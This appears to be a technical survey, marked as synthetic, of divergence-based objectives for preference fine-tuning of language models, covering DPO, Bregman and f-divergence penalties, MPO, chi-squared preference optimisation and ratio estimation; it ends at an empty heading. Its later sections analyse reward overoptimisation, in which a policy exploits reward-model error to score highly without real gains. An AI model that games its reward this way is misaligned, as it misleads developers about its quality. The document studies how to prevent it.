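# Bregman-divergence objectives for fine-tuning language models on preferences, and their relation to direct preference optimisation

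## Preference data, reward models, DPO and Bregman divergences

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model towards the kinds of response that people favour. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then raises the probability of responses like the chosen ones, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reduced this procedure to a single loss function on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has become a common starting point for new methods. Some of these use a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference built from a convex function, which the mathematician Lev Bregman introduced in 1967.

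In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference fine-tuning as part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. Instruction fine-tuning first teaches the model to answer questions, and preference fine-tuning then shapes style and other qualities that people easily recognise but struggle to specify. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

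### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (the winner) and a dispreferred response y_l (the loser). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline, and drafts the message. The dispreferred response advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

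The model being trained is called the policy, written π, or π_θ when its adjustable parameters θ matter. The term comes from reinforcement learning and here just means a probability distribution over responses. The probability that the model produces response y to prompt x is π(y|x). A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen model from which training starts, usually one that has been instruction fine-tuned. When the original model for a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute to maximise the likelihood of the preferred responses.

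Annotators who see the same pair do not all choose alike, so the data call for a model of choice with some randomness in it. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a reward r(x,y), a single number, and makes the probability of a win depend on the difference:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula.

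Scoring each response with one number limits which preferences the model can represent. If annotators usually prefer A to B and B to C, the model implies that they prefer A to C even more often, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which they usually prefer C to A. A single reward function also treats all annotators as members of one population. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tends to make the trained model favour the majority's preferences.

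Fitting a reward model means training a separate network to produce r. The network typically starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with an added linear layer that outputs one number. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices or, equivalently, minimises

L(r) = −E log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where E denotes the average over preference pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences. It cannot fix the level of the rewards: adding the same constant to every response for a given prompt leaves every difference, and so every predicted choice, as it was. Some developers therefore shift the rewards to an average of zero, which costs nothing.

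### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the standard recipe trains the policy to maximise

E r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty built on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of two distributions:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because a policy optimised for reward alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

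The objective has an exact solution if the policy may be any distribution at all. For one prompt, write it as a single sum:

Σ_y π(y|x) ( r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ).

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ).

This has the form of a KL divergence, except that the inner denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Its sum is the partition function,

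Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper probability distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the expression to minimise becomes KL(π‖π_opt) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_opt, the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward.

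A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing its entries by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.32 leaves a net value of 1.03. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 but a KL divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so its net value would be 0.39, lower than the reference model's 0.70.

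Lowering β to 0.5 moves the optimum to about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, while raising it to 5 gives 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, which is close to the starting distribution. With the KL penalty, bad responses such as A become rarer but always keep some probability, whatever the value of β, because an exponential is never zero.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π_opt is hard to use because its partition function is a sum over every response the model could write. Zeng and colleagues put the vocabulary of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, at 128,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁵¹ possible responses of just ten tokens. The conventional method is to approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the penalty, and adjusts the policy.

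DPO takes a different route, by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same copy of it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards, and in the difference the two copies cancel:

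r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

In the example, the log-ratio of optimum to reference is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A. Each equals the true reward minus log Z, which is about 1.03. The two log-ratios therefore differ by 2, exactly the difference in reward.

Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy in the place of the optimal one. The right-hand side becomes the margin,

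u = β ( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ),

and the reward-model loss becomes the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E log σ(u) = E log(1 + e^(−u)).

Computing u takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Training requires no separate reward network and no sampling. The DPO experiments used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts. The derivation also extends to rankings of more than two responses, since the partition function cancels there for the same reason.

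At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so u = 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight proportional to σ(−u), which is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

How far the margin should grow depends on how often annotators agree. Suppose they prefer C to A 88% of the time, as rewards of 2 and 0 imply. The average loss over many such comparisons is 0.69 at u = 0, falls to 0.37 at u = 2, and rises to 0.49 at u = 4. The minimum is at u = 2, the true reward difference. If the dataset holds only one comparison of C with A, and C won it, the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as u grows. The optimum of DPO therefore assumes unlimited data, but real datasets often contain a single label for each pair.

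Replacing the reward network with log-ratios does not rule out any reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if π_ref gives every response a positive probability, any reward function can be shifted for each prompt to give exactly one function of the form β log(π/π_ref). The shift changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, observe that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep real models from reaching the optimum, so the form of the loss may matter.

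### Bregman divergences and f-divergences

The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. Pick a point q, draw the tangent there, and move along to another point p. The gap between the graph and the tangent at p is the Bregman divergence:

B_h(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − h′(q)(p − q).

The convex function h is the generator. The gap is the error from extrapolating h linearly from q to p. It is zero when p = q and, if h is strictly convex, positive otherwise.

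For h(t) = t², the tangent at q = 3 has height 9 and slope 6, so it reaches 21 at p = 5, where h is 25. The gap is 4, which is (5 − 3)², and the generator t² gives the squared distance for any pair of points. For h(t) = t log t, the gap is p log(p/q) − p + q. This is 0.39 when q = 1 and p = 2, but 0.31 when q = 2 and p = 1. A Bregman divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the points can change its value.

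For probability distributions p and q over several responses, the generator Φ takes the whole distribution as its input, and a sum over responses replaces the single slope term:

D_Φ(p, q) = Φ(p) − Φ(q) − Σ_i Φ_i(q) (p_i − q_i),

where Φ_i is the slope of Φ in the direction of the i-th probability. The generator Φ(p) = Σ p_i² again gives the squared distance, Σ (p_i − q_i)². Between the KL optimum of the example and its reference model this comes to about 0.21.

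The generator that leads to KL is negative entropy, Φ(p) = Σ p_i log p_i. Its slope in direction i at q is log q_i + 1, so

D_Φ(p, q) = Σ p_i log p_i − Σ q_i log q_i − Σ (p_i − q_i)(log q_i + 1) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i) − Σ (p_i − q_i).

Both distributions sum to one, so the last sum is zero, leaving KL(p‖q), which in the example is the 0.32 found earlier. An appendix to *Information geometric bound on general chemical reaction networks* (2023) does the same computation for the wider family Σ p_i (log p_i − α) and gets KL for every α. This is because adding a linear function to any generator changes the graph and its tangents by the same amount at each point, so the gap between them stays the same.

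An f-divergence also starts from a convex function, but it uses that function differently. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, set the two definitions side by side. For a convex f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(p, q) = Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i).

Here only the ratio p_i/q_i goes into the function, and there is no tangent. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL again, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, Σ (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, which is the squared distance with each term divided by q_i. Because of that division, a given change in probability counts more when the response is rare. Raising one response's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds one millionth to the squared distance, and so does raising another's from 0.500 to 0.501, but the first change adds 500 times as much as the second to the χ² divergence.

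Bregman divergences and f-divergences also behave differently when responses are merged. Suppose the policy in the example moves from the reference probabilities to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The squared distance is 0.06. If B and C are then treated as one response, for instance because they are paraphrases of each other, the squared distance rises to 0.08, even though the comparison now contains less information. An f-divergence can never increase under such a merger, and KL falls from 0.0835 to 0.0823. Jiao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, KL is the only divergence that belongs to both families. With three or more outcomes, it is also the only Bregman divergence that never increases when the data are processed.

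This result depends on the order of the arguments. The penalty in preference fine-tuning is KL(π‖π_ref), with the policy first, and it belongs to both families. The opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), is still an f-divergence, but it is not a Bregman divergence with the policy as its first argument and the reference as its second. The names "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably identify the order, because Kim and colleagues call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL, while Zeng and colleagues call it the forward KL.

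### Penalty, loss and update rule

Preference fine-tuning can use a Bregman divergence to penalise departures from the reference model. The objective is then expected reward minus β D_Φ(π, π_ref), and setting Φ to negative entropy gives the standard KL-regularised objective. Zeng and colleagues write the general problem with an arbitrary convex cost as the penalty. Researchers have also used f-divergences, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses that family as a whole. Changing the penalty generally changes the optimal policy, because the exponential reweighting derived above is specific to KL.

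A Bregman divergence can also serve as the loss that fits the policy to the preference data. For each pair, Kim and colleagues use it to compare the annotators' odds that y_l beats y_w with the policy's odds. Choosing the generator that corresponds to logistic regression recovers DPO. Averaged over many annotators, the DPO loss on a pair equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the annotators' split of votes and the split the policy predicts. This KL divergence compares distributions over two outcomes, "y_w wins" and "y_l wins", and does not measure the distance between the policy and the reference model.

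A Bregman divergence can also appear in the update rule. At each training step, a method can penalise the new policy's distance from the current policy instead of from the fixed reference model. When a Bregman divergence measures this distance, the method is called mirror descent. If negative entropy generates the divergence, the penalty is again a KL divergence.

A proposal to replace "the KL" in preference fine-tuning with a Bregman divergence could therefore mean any of these changes, and they have different effects. Two of them appear in separate parts of the DPO formula. The log-ratios inside the margin u come from the KL penalty, and the function −log σ applied to u comes from the loss.

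## Bregman divergences as the penalty for leaving the reference model

DPO's margin contains log-ratios because DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty. A different Bregman penalty would replace the log-ratios with another function, and some Bregman penalties would not yield a usable loss.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, give a reason to use a Bregman divergence as the penalty. Developers often fine-tune in rounds, using the policy from one round as the reference model for the next. Zhou and colleagues therefore require that the best reference model for any policy be that policy itself, whatever rewards come next. They show that if a penalty has this property and is defined as a loss minus its minimum, it must be a Bregman divergence.

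### The optimum for a general generator

Suppose the generator is a sum of separate terms, one per response, and write Φ(p) for the term of a response with probability p. For a single prompt, the objective to maximise is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y [ Φ(π(y)) − Φ(π_ref(y)) − Φ′(π_ref(y)) (π(y) − π_ref(y)) ].

The probabilities must sum to one, and none may be negative. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the sum. Each response also has its own multiplier μ(y), which keeps π(y) from going below zero and is itself zero whenever π(y) is positive. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

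r(y) = β [ Φ′(π(y)) − Φ′(π_ref(y)) ] + λ − μ(y).

If a response still has nonzero probability after fine-tuning, its reward is therefore β times the change in Φ′ from the reference model to the fine-tuned model, plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt.

For negative entropy, Φ(p) = p log p and Φ′(p) = log p + 1. The formula becomes π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λ)/β), the familiar KL optimum, in which rewards multiply the reference probabilities. The quadratic generator Φ(p) = p²/2 has Φ′(p) = p, which gives π(y) = π_ref(y) + (r(y) − λ)/β. Rewards now add to the reference probabilities, so a given reward advantage adds as much probability to a rare response as to a common one.

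The table applies three generators to the earlier example with β = 1. The generator −log p, which gives the Itakura–Saito divergence, has Φ′(p) = −1/p.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum for p log p (KL) | Optimum for p²/2 | Optimum for −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

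For the quadratic, if all three responses kept some probability, λ would be 1 and the formula would give −0.5, 0.3 and 1.2. A's probability cannot be negative, so it is exactly zero. The other two must then sum to one, which raises λ to 1.25 and gives 0.05 and 0.95. With −log p, the policy barely moves, and A remains the most likely response despite having the lowest reward.

### Why a zero probability breaks the substitution

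DPO recovers reward differences from the policy. With the quadratic generator, the change in Φ′ is 0.75 for C and −0.5 for A, a difference of 1.25, but their rewards differ by 2. The missing 0.75 is μ(A), which can't be recovered from the policy because the optimal probabilities would still be 0, 0.05 and 0.95 if A's reward were −100 instead of 0.

A DPO-style loss built on this generator would therefore train the model towards the wrong policy. If annotators prefer C to A 88% of the time, the margin should be 2, but the largest margin any policy can reach in the example is 1.3, when it gives C all the probability and A none.

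A generator avoids this problem if its slope Φ′(p) falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero. Near zero, raising a response's probability then reduces the penalty faster than it can reduce the expected reward, so the optimum gives every response a positive probability. Every μ(y) is therefore zero, and the shared λ cancels between the two responses of a preference pair, as in DPO. Both p log p and −log p ensure this, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. The generator p²/2 does not, because its slope at zero is zero.

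### Responses with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰

The choice of generator matters far more for long responses than the three-response example suggests, because their probabilities are much smaller. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.4, has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

For small changes, Φ′(π) − Φ′(π_ref) is roughly Φ″(π_ref) times (π − π_ref). The relative change in a response's probability is therefore about

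(r(y) − λ) / ( β p Φ″(p) ), with p = π_ref(y).

For negative entropy, p Φ″(p) equals 1 at every p, so a given change in reward changes the probabilities of common and rare responses by the same proportion. For the quadratic generator, p Φ″(p) equals p. For a response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, the formula then gives a proportional change 10⁴⁰ times as large as under negative entropy, far outside the range where the approximation holds. For −log p, p Φ″(p) equals 1/p, so the probability of such a response hardly changes.

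Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy moves all its probability onto one response that had probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model. The KL penalty is 0.1 × 92 = 9.2. If the other responses were similarly rare, the quadratic penalty is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. The optimal policy under the quadratic penalty then produces that response every time if its reward is at least about 0.1 higher than every other response's.

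In a DPO-type loss, the same generator has the opposite problem. Doubling the probability of y_w from 10⁻⁴⁰ adds only 10⁻⁴¹ to the margin, so the loss stays at log 2 and its gradient is practically zero. Raising β to 10⁴⁰ would make the loss respond normally to this change, but would hold a shorter response with probability 10⁻²⁰ almost fixed. A given relative change in probability shifts the margin equally at every p only if p Φ″(p) is constant. The only separable generators with this property are multiples of p log p plus a linear function, all of which give KL up to a constant factor.

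### Mirror Preference Optimization

Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, built a family of training objectives on Bregman penalties and let an automatic search choose among them. They call it Mirror Preference Optimization (MPO), after the term "mirror map" for a generator in mirror descent. They start from expected reward minus β D_Φ(π, π_ref), restrict Φ to generators with an infinitely steep slope at zero, and substitute the resulting reward formula into a preference loss. For each pair, training then maximises

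g( β [ Φ′(π(y_w)) − Φ′(π_ref(y_w)) − Φ′(π(y_l)) + Φ′(π_ref(y_l)) ] ),

where g is any increasing function. The generator Φ comes from the penalty and g from the loss, so the family varies both. Choosing Φ′ = log and g = log σ recovers DPO.

A one-step version treats the reference as uniform, so the two π_ref terms cancel and no separate reference model is needed. It also adds a supervised term that rewards imitating y_w. With log π(y_w) as that term and Φ′(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the objective becomes odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), an existing method that compares the odds of the two responses. When a whole response has a probability near 10⁻⁴⁰, its odds and probability are almost identical, so ORPO's generator acts like negative entropy.

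### From steps to whole sequences

The proof of the MPO formula has a gap. Alfano and colleagues describe an agent that takes one action at a time, as a language model writes one token at a time, and define the penalty through the agent's action distributions at each step. But the proof differentiates with respect to the probability of the complete sequence, which is the product of the step probabilities, as though the generator were applied directly to that product.

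When Φ′ is the logarithm, summing its changes over the tokens gives the same result as applying it to the probability of the whole response, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. The two results differ for other generators. Suppose a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.25 and 0.2 under the reference model. For the generator −log p, Φ′ changes by 2 and 2.5 at the two tokens, which sum to 4.5, but it changes by 15 between the whole-response probabilities, 0.05 and 0.2. The logarithm gives log 4 ≈ 1.39 either way.

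The formula holds if the penalty is defined over complete responses from the start, but that definition involves probabilities like 10⁻⁴⁰. Penalising single tokens would keep the numbers moderate but complicate the loss. When the loss is derived by working backwards through the response, each step adds a term that depends on the whole token distribution at that point. These terms are all zero for KL, but for other divergences they generally don't cancel, because the preferred and dispreferred responses pass through different points.

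### What the search found

The search represented Φ′, g and the supervised term as small neural networks constrained to be increasing functions. It used an evolution strategy, which perturbs the parameters at random and moves them towards the perturbations that perform best. In each generation, the search produced 256 variants of the objective, trained an agent with each, and scored each agent on 100 trajectories. A full search on the main task ran for 256 generations, training about 65,000 agents.

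That task used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated ant that had learned to run on four legs had to learn to run without using one of them. The original agent scored 1,700 under the new rule, and an agent trained directly for that rule scored 3,900. For the preference data, a simulated Bradley–Terry judge ranked 1,280 pairs of trajectories. Alfano and colleagues also tried data with 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, and data of mixed quality, where both trajectories in a pair could come from the same agent.

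The table shows average scores over 25 agents. All four search results come from searches on the data with 10% of labels flipped. "Two-step" objectives start from a reference model, as DPO does.

| Method | Original data | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| Two-step search, g = log σ | 3,551 | 2,784 | 3,190 | 1,569 |
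| Two-step search, learned g | 3,701 | 3,178 | 3,490 | 2,074 |
| One-step search, g = log σ | 3,789 | 3,210 | 3,813 | 3,279 |
| One-step search, learned g | 3,861 | 3,075 | 3,724 | 1,771 |

The two-step search with g fixed is the cleanest test of the penalty because only the generator could change, and it recovered DPO. Alfano and colleagues conclude that KL was the best Bregman penalty they could find and that the improvements came from changing g. The two-step results support this, since learning g raised the score on all four datasets.

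In the one-step results, the search with g fixed again settled on logarithms, but it also adjusted β and the weight of the supervised term. Those changes alone more than doubled DPO's score on the data with 30% of labels flipped. Learning g in the same search lowered three of the four scores. The best result on noisy data, 3,417 with 30% of labels flipped, used a learned g but came from a separate search on that dataset.

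Most of the learned objectives did not transfer to language models. Those with a learned g performed poorly, and those with g = log σ performed much like the existing method they reproduced. Alfano and colleagues suspect that the learned functions overfitted to the ant task, whose data covered the possible situations well. The functions also had a regular shape only for log-probabilities between −14 and −8, whereas a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ has a logarithm of −92.

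For their main language-model test, the researchers instead designed an objective by hand. It begins with imitation of the preferred responses and gradually shifts towards a term that keeps strengthening the model's preference for y_w even after the model already favours it. They compared it with DPO on three pairings of a 7-billion-parameter model with a dataset, using another language model to judge responses against GPT-4's. The best version won 35.4%, 39.4% and 41.6% of comparisons, against 30.7%, 37.9% and 32.8% for DPO. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the figures were 29.1%, 33.8% and 30.6%, against 31.0%, 32.8% and 29.5%. The objective contains only logarithms of probabilities and no reference model, so the test doesn't show how a Bregman penalty other than KL would perform on language.

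### Penalties on the ratio

An f-divergence avoids the problem of scale because its function acts on the ratio t = π(y)/π_ref(y). Doubling a response's probability gives t = 2 whether it started at 0.3 or at 10⁻⁴⁰. With the penalty β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(t), the same Lagrange calculation gives

r(y) = β f′(t) + λ

for every response that keeps some probability.

KL is both a Bregman divergence, with Φ(p) = p log p, and an f-divergence, with f(t) = t log t. Jiao and colleagues proved that only KL and its multiples are both. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result about losses that depend only on the probability predicted for the response that occurs. When more than two responses are possible, the logarithmic loss is the only such loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. They warn that methods that replace KL, such as MPO, risk losing this property. For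 the quadratic generator, the matching loss when response i occurs is −p_i plus half the sum of the squared probabilities, where p_i is the probability predicted for i. That sum is the same for every response, so it cancels in reward differences, and the optimum derived earlier still holds.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, turned the ratio formula into a method called f-DPO, with the loss

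−log σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) ),

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the preferred and dispreferred responses. As with Bregman penalties, the substitution is safe if f′ falls to minus infinity at zero. The last column of the table applies each penalty to the three-response example with β = 1.

| Penalty | f′(t), up to a constant | Keeps every response above zero | Optimum for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
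| KL(π‖π_ref) | log t | Yes | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −1/t | Yes | 0.21, 0.22, 0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2t/(1 + t)) | Yes | 0.06, 0.13, 0.81 |
| Half of χ² | t | Not always | 0.15, 0.39, 0.46 |

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public dataset of dialogue preferences. The standard KL penalty gave the highest accuracy, 67.2%, and the least varied responses, with an entropy of 12.25. The Jensen–Shannon penalty gave similar results, with 66.8% accuracy and an entropy of 12.31. Using KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty raised entropy to 13.01 but lowered accuracy to 54.3%, barely better than guessing.

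The shape of f′ may explain part of that fall. For KL(π_ref‖π), −1/t starts at −1 and stays below zero, so making the preferred response more likely can add at most β to the margin. Any further reduction in the loss must come from making the dispreferred response less likely. Alfano and colleagues also tested f-DPO on the simulated ant. The Jensen–Shannon version scored 3,621 (standard error 50) against 3,528 (58) for DPO on the original data, and 1,633 (123) against 1,519 (140) with 30% of labels flipped. Either gap could be due to chance.

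Kim and colleagues classify f-DPO as a method that doesn't preserve DPO's optimum. This is by design, because f-DPO is meant to recover the optimum of its own penalty, and does so with unlimited data. The last column of the table shows how far the optima of different penalties can differ.

### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, wanted a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy drifts towards responses that the preference data hardly cover and where the estimated reward is unreliable. The χ² divergence penalises large ratios of policy to reference probability much more heavily than KL does, but it can also reduce a response's probability to zero. In the example with β = 0.5, a penalty of half the χ² divergence gives A a probability of 0, B 0.36 and C 0.64.

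Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty of the same strength. The derivative of the combined function is t + log t, up to a constant, and the logarithm restores the infinite slope at zero. With β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities become 0.173, 0.345 and 0.482, so A keeps a nonzero probability. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation, replaces each log t in DPO's loss with t + log t. It also clips the margin, because t can become very large.

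The term added to KL limits how much a response's probability can grow, while the KL term limits how much it can shrink. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits the ratio t to about 1 + R/β, while KL alone allows about exp(R/β), both up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions are 11 and about 22,000. Both penalties let a response's probability fall to about exp(−R/β) of its value under the reference model.

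In the main theorem, a policy's coverage number is the average of π/π_ref over that policy's own responses, and it measures how well the data cover the policy. In the example, a policy that always answers C has a coverage number of 5, because the reference model answers C a fifth of the time. χ²-preference optimisation needs a number of preference pairs roughly proportional to a comparison policy's coverage number divided by ε² to come within ε of that policy's expected reward. For DPO, the number of pairs needed can instead depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

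The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a policy class that contains the optimum. Its constants grow exponentially with the reward range. The best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know, but choosing β from the number of pairs alone gives a somewhat weaker guarantee. If a policy always gives one particular 100-token response that has probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference model, its coverage number is 10⁴⁰. The theorem is therefore informative only about policies that spread their probability over responses the reference model could plausibly write.

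*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* extends the theory to training that collects new comparisons as it goes, for any f whose slope is infinite at zero. In each round, its main algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a preference, and refits the reward model. It then adds a bonus to responses whose reward is still uncertain to encourage the policy to explore them. The total shortfall from the regularised optimum over T rounds grows in proportion to log T. A second algorithm, which needs less computation, uses the derivative of f to guide exploration, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

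The bound for the main algorithm includes the largest value of 1/(t f″(t)), a constant that depends on the penalty. This constant is 1 for KL and below 1 for a mixture of χ² and KL. For KL(π_ref‖π) it equals the largest ratio t, which can be huge. The bounds don't rank the trained models by quality, because each one limits the shortfall from its own penalty's optimum.

### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

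Even an exact solution of the KL-regularised objective can perform badly if the reward is inaccurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true utility plus an error and examine how often the error is extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

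Suppose that, under the reference model, a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so the average reward is 2. A policy that produces rewards above one million with probability 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in a trillion, raises the average to about 202, with a KL divergence of only 0.0017. If the extreme rewards come from errors and utility has a light tail, average utility hardly changes.

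The closed-form KL optimum is also undefined when the reward is heavy-tailed, because its partition function, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model, is then infinite for every β.

For the same change of policy, the χ² divergence is about 10,000. In general, the rise in average reward cannot exceed the square root of the χ² divergence times the reward's variance, so a χ² penalty restrains the policy if the variance is finite. A quadratic Bregman penalty gives far less protection than KL because, in the example, ½ Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))² is at most 10⁻⁸.

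Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's utility grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper limit, the reward model's error is independent of utility, and both have light tails. They doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of utility.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but found none that would let a policy gain much reward at a small KL divergence. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error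 but does not prove it, and they caution that future sources of reward may behave differently.

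## How the Bregman loss is derived from ratio estimation

Most of the methods so far changed the log-ratios inside DPO's margin u and kept the function −log σ. Kim and colleagues instead keep the KL penalty, and with it the margin, but replace −log σ with a loss based on a Bregman divergence. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), adapts a solution to an older problem in statistics, estimating the ratio of two probability distributions from samples.

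### Estimating a ratio from two samples

Suppose a statistician has one sample from a distribution p_nu (the numerator) and another from p_de (the denominator), and wants to estimate the ratio ρ(x) = p_nu(x)/p_de(x). One use of this ratio is to correct for covariate shift, where the inputs a model meets after training follow a different distribution from its training inputs. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, point out that standard methods such as maximum likelihood are then no longer consistent, so more data need not lead to the right answer. Weighting each training example by the ratio of test density to training density restores consistency, but requires an estimate of that ratio.

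Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, warn that estimating both densities and dividing them is unreliable in high dimensions, because dividing by an estimate can magnify errors. If the true densities at some point are 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio is 2, but an error of 0.005 in each estimate can turn it into 0.025/0.005 = 5 or 0.015/0.015 = 1. Ordinary regression doesn't work either, because the data contain no measurements of the ratio ρ(x) to fit.

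A Bregman divergence gets around this. Let R(x) be a model of the ratio, and average the divergence between ρ and R over the denominator distribution:

D_h(ρ, R) = E_de[ h(ρ) − h(R) − h′(R)(ρ − R) ].

The term h(ρ) doesn't depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The unknown ρ then remains only in −E_de[h′(R)ρ]. Multiplying by ρ = p_nu/p_de inside an average over p_de turns it into an average over p_nu, which leaves

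E_de[ h′(R)R − h(R) ] − E_nu[ h′(R) ].

Both averages can be estimated from the two samples. The step works for every generator because a tangent is a straight line, so ρ appears in the relevant term only as a multiplier. Most other measures of error lack this property. For example, the squared difference of logarithms contains the product log ρ · log R, whose expected value can't be obtained by averaging over either sample.

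### Logistic regression, KLIEP, LSIF and Basu's divergence

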